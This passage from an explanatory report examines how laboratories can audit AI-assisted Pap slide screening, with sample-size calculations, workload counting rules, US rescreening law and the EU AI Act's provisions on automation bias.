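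The order of the list could make this worse. Among the top five slides of each day, 17 percent were abnormal, compared with about 3 percent in the bottom quarter. People demand more evidence when targets become rare, so a reader working down the list would probably be less willing to call a slide abnormal as she approached the software's misses. She also can't rely on the score to tell when abnormal slides are rare, because the program scales it within each day. The top slide scores high even on a day without any abnormal slides, as on eight of the 42 days.

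In the assisted arm of the Manchester trial, the old double check, in which a second person skimmed each negative slide for 90 seconds, recovered 21 slides that were finally classified as high-grade. A laboratory that adopted Kurita's workflow would have to show that the ranking recovers more than such a check did.

### Re-reading slides that the machine cleared

A laboratory can have someone fully read a random sample of the slides that the software passed as normal. This targets omission errors, which otherwise come to light only if a woman later develops a lesion. Bao and colleagues used this method at scale in Hubei, where a panel re-read about a tenth of the normal slides.

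The sample has to be surprisingly large. Suppose the software misses one abnormal slide in every 200 it clears, and the laboratory wants to know this rate to within half its value, or between 0.25 and 0.75 percent. The usual formula is

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / d²

where p is the expected rate (0.005) and d the margin (0.0025). It gives about 3,060 slides. The table shows what other sample sizes would achieve if the expected number of misses turned up.

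| Slides re-read | Misses expected | 95 percent interval for the miss rate | Days of work at 100 slides a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | one in 7,900 to one in 36 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 5 | one in 620 to one in 86 | 10 |
| 3,060 | 15 | one in 360 to one in 124 | 31 |
| 10,000 | 50 | one in 270 to one in 152 | 100 |

A laboratory that re-read only 200 slides would find no misses 37 percent of the time and might conclude that the software was perfect.

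The precision depends almost entirely on the number of misses found, and about 15 are enough for this margin whatever the miss rate. For HSIL, where the true miss rate may be one in 10,000, the laboratory would need to re-read roughly 150,000 slides. Random re-reading can therefore monitor common, mild misses but not the rare ones that matter most. To find those, it makes more sense to re-read slides from women who are more likely to have lesions. According to CAP Today, the magazine of the College of American Pathologists, some laboratories rescreen every negative Pap test from women who tested positive for HPV. Laboratories need to count those slides separately, because they would inflate an estimate of the miss rate for all women.

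The person who re-reads the slides also makes mistakes. If she finds 70 percent of the abnormal slides and wrongly flags 1 percent of the normal ones, she will flag about 41 of the 3,060 slides, only 11 of them real misses. Counting all 41 as misses gives a miss rate of one in 75. If a panel then removes the false alarms, the rate falls to one in 280, which is too low. Dividing that rate by 0.7 would correct it, but only if the laboratory knows that she finds 70 percent.

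### Known abnormal slides in the daily queue

A laboratory can test whether a reader stays attentive after long runs of normal slides by hiding slides with a known diagnosis among the day's work and counting how many she identifies. Staff can easily do this with digital slides by inserting a copy under an invented name, as long as the result never reaches a real patient's record.

The hospital study of mammograms used hidden cancers to measure how many radiologists missed, and they missed far more in routine work than in a later test session. The study did not address whether hidden cases also make readers more careful. They might, because if a queue of cleared slides has one lesion in 205, hiding one more in every 205 would roughly double the number of lesions.

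Hiding one slide a day gives an estimate of an individual cytologist's sensitivity in about ten weeks. A cytologist who found 45 of 50 would have a sensitivity somewhere between 79 and 96 percent. But if staff hide only slides that the software displays well, the exercise does little to test how the cytologist copes with a gallery that leaves out the abnormal cells.

The United States already tests cytologists each year on ten slides with known diagnoses, and they must score at least 90 percent. Those who fail repeatedly must complete 35 hours of training before reading Pap slides again. If each slide were scored simply as right or wrong, a cytologist who is right 80 percent of the time would pass 38 percent of the time, and one who is right 95 percent of the time would fail 9 percent of the time. Cytologists also know when they are being tested, and the mammography result suggests they do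 better then than on an ordinary day.

### Comparing overrides with later results

Casu also recommends that laboratories track who overruled whom, and whether the person or the AI turned out to be right. The laboratory would store the software's output, the cytologist's diagnosis and any later biopsy or HPV result. Such a log could reveal wrong overrides as well as commission errors, but Casu reports no trial of it. The nearest precedent in cytology is the Manchester review, in which pathologists re-examined the fields that the machine had displayed in cases where lesions were missed.

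Part of the routine is already compulsory in the United States. Laboratories there must compare reports of HSIL or cancer with any biopsy result they hold and re-examine the woman's negative slides from the previous five years. The rule does not require them to record what software showed the reader.

The main weakness of a log is that results arrive unevenly. The reviewer in the invented laboratory cleared 1,026 flagged slides, 18 of them wrongly. Women with a negative report seldom have a biopsy. If 5 percent of them had one within a year, the log would reveal about one of the 18 errors. Most women whose grade she had raised to HSIL would have a biopsy, so the log would soon record many of her false alarms. She would look too cautious, even though her more serious errors were the slides she wrongly cleared.

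An HPV test on the fluid left in the vial could correct some of this. A woman with a cleared slide and a negative HPV test is very unlikely to have a lesion, so a second cytologist would need to check only the cleared slides from HPV-positive women. This does not help in countries where only HPV-positive women have cytology. Genius does not propose a grade that the cytologist could override, so the log would have to record which tiles the gallery contained and which ones the cytologist marked.

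### Showing uncertainty and reasons

Software can display its confidence or highlight what led to its answer, so that reviewers know when to doubt it and make fewer commission errors. Casu believes that such displays can substantially reduce uncritical acceptance, but the experiments in earlier sections are less encouraging. An AI's probabilities helped radiologists when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, but harmed them in uncertain cases, where a display is supposed to help most. Less experienced pathologists accepted the throat biopsy software's errors despite its low-confidence marks. Explaining the algorithm made no significant difference in the prostate experiment, and the physicians who tried the nasal cytology tool hardly ever corrected its written reasons. Only the nasal study comes from cytology, and it was too small to show whether giving reasons improves diagnosis.

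A confidence figure can also be wrong in a predictable way. Developers often train and tune software on sets with far more abnormal slides than a laboratory sees. Suppose that half the slides in such a set were abnormal and that the software's figures were accurate there. In a laboratory where 4 percent are abnormal, the correct odds are

displayed odds × (0.04 / 0.96)

After correction for the laboratory's own population, a displayed probability of 90 percent (odds of 9) becomes 27 percent (odds of 0.375), and a displayed 50 percent becomes 4 percent. A cytologist who took the 90 percent literally would report too many slides as abnormal. After some weeks she would notice that about three in four of these slides were normal, and might start to ignore the figure even when it was right. Developers can make the correction before they show the number, but it has to match the population of the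 laboratory using it.

### What the rules require in December 2026

| Rule | What the reviewer must do | Does it require proof that her review catches errors? |
|---|---|---|
| US daily limit | Examine at most 100 slides in 24 hours, over at least eight hours | No |
| US rescreening | Have a share of her negative slides re-read | In part: it checks negative reports |
| US annual test | Score 90 percent on ten slides | No; it tests diagnosis without regard to software |
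| Genius label | View the whole gallery, and use the microscope if uncertain | No, although the maker ran a trial before authorisation |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Nothing directly; the duty falls on the system's provider | No |

### Daily limits and how slides count

Limits on slides per day are meant to prevent fatigue and hurried reading. The federal maximum is 100, and the laboratory's technical supervisor must set a personal limit for each cytologist based on performance and reassess it at least every six months. Someone who reads for four hours may examine at most 50 slides.

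States can set stricter limits. New York's limit is 80 slides, and only time spent examining slides counts towards the eight hours. In August 2026 the state's public health laboratory, the Wadsworth Center (2026), published a proposal to raise the limit to 100.

In 2010, the FDA issued a method for counting machine-assisted slides because laboratories had been counting them in different ways, according to a presentation published by the CDC (2016), the US public health agency. A full manual review counts as one slide, or 4.8 minutes. A review of only the fields selected by the machine counts as half a slide, and both reviews together count as one and a half. CAP Today's *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers* explains that a reviewer who sees an abnormality in the fields must therefore add a full slide to the half already counted. The same values apply to Genius.

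This method charges a reader for her doubts. If she takes a share f of her cases to the glass slide, the most she can read in a day is

100 / (0.5 + f)

She can read 200 cases a day if she never reviews the glass slide, 167 if she reviews it for one case in ten, and 133 if she reviews it for one in four. At the limit, each glass slide she reviews means she can read two fewer galleries. The rule measures work fairly, but it rewards readers who are never uncertain. The Manchester readers, who had a similar reason not to mark doubtful cells, reported fewer low-grade slides. The incentive should be weak in a laboratory such as the one in Dallas, where cytologists average about 95 cases a day.

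Some recommendations are stricter than the law. One set, reported by CAP Today, advises that the average in a laboratory should not exceed 70 slides a day by the same counting method, which would be 140 Genius galleries. It also counts breaks as non-screening time. Little evidence supports any particular limit. For example, Hologic's study of reading speed with Genius did not test a 200-gallery day.

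### Rescreening and the label

Federal law requires laboratories to rescreen at least 10 percent of the gynaecological cases that their cytologists interpreted as negative. The sample must include both randomly selected cases and cases from women at higher than average risk. The first reader should not know which slides a colleague will choose. A one-person laboratory is exempt.

This rule comes closest to requiring proof. A laboratory that reports about 31,000 negative slides a year would rescreen some 3,100, enough for the precision in the example above if most of the sample were random. The Dallas laboratory already has more than 20 times that many rereadings. But the law sets the sample size without setting an acceptable miss rate. Rescreening also checks the final report, so it cannot show whether the gallery left out a missed lesion or the cytologist dismissed it. And because the law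 covers cases that a person interpreted, its wording does not seem to include slides that software archives unread, where an audit matters most. The instructions for such software may require other checks.

Laboratories must also follow the manufacturer's instructions, which gives the label some legal force. Genius was the only AI system for Pap tests that the FDA had cleared as of May 2026, according to Stanek-Widera and colleagues. Hologic's label for Genius allows only trained staff to use it. The company warns that performance may vary between sites because patients and reading habits differ, so it tells each laboratory to run its own quality controls. For cytologists new to the system, it suggests only that laboratories "consider" extra measures, such as re-reviewing some of their cases. Each laboratory decides whether to re-review any cases, and how many.

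Before authorising Genius, the FDA reviewed evidence on the combined performance of reader and software, and a usability study in which 15 people worked through scenarios at the review station. Showing that users can operate the station safely does not show that they would notice when a gallery lacks the abnormal cells. The performance trial was too small to show whether readers miss more of the worst lesions with Genius. Teams called cancer slides negative in four of 96 readings with Genius and in one of 96 with the microscope, a difference that could easily be chance. The agency relies on design checks, performance data and labelling to guard against both missed cells and misread images, and also on user training for misread images.

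### The European AI Act

The AI Act is the only one of these rules that names automation bias. Its section on human oversight (European Commission, *Article 14*, current text) requires providers to supply high-risk systems in a form that enables the people overseeing them to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse that output. The overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely on the output too much.

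A manual with a clear warning and a button for changing the answer might largely meet this requirement. The Act requires separate confirmation by at least two people only for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face to a database, so it does not require a second reader for a cancer test.

*Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's awareness requirement is hard to enforce and that the focus on providers neglects design and context, which also cause the bias. The experiments support this criticism. Mackworth found that observers' detection declined even when they were urged to pay attention, and the misses in Manchester followed partly from how the machine divided up the slide. Warning reviewers about the bias does not reduce the number of slides in their queue or change what the gallery leaves out.

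Article 14 does not yet apply to cytology software. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July, sets 2 August 2028 as the start date for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. The law firm Taylor Wessing explains that these products include laboratory diagnostics that need an outside body's assessment, as most AI diagnostics do, and that the date was previously 2 August 2027. The regulation exempts systems on the market by the 2028 date unless their design changes significantly, so a laboratory could keep using an unchanged Pap classifier that never had to meet Article 14. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include some public hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030.

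The requirement could still change before it applies. The Commission may limit AI Act duties that duplicate device law, and according to Taylor Wessing it proposed in December 2025 to make device law the main framework for medical AI. Anyone who provides or uses AI in the EU, including laboratories, must already take measures to help their staff understand it. Before the July regulation softened this duty, they had to ensure a sufficient level of understanding.
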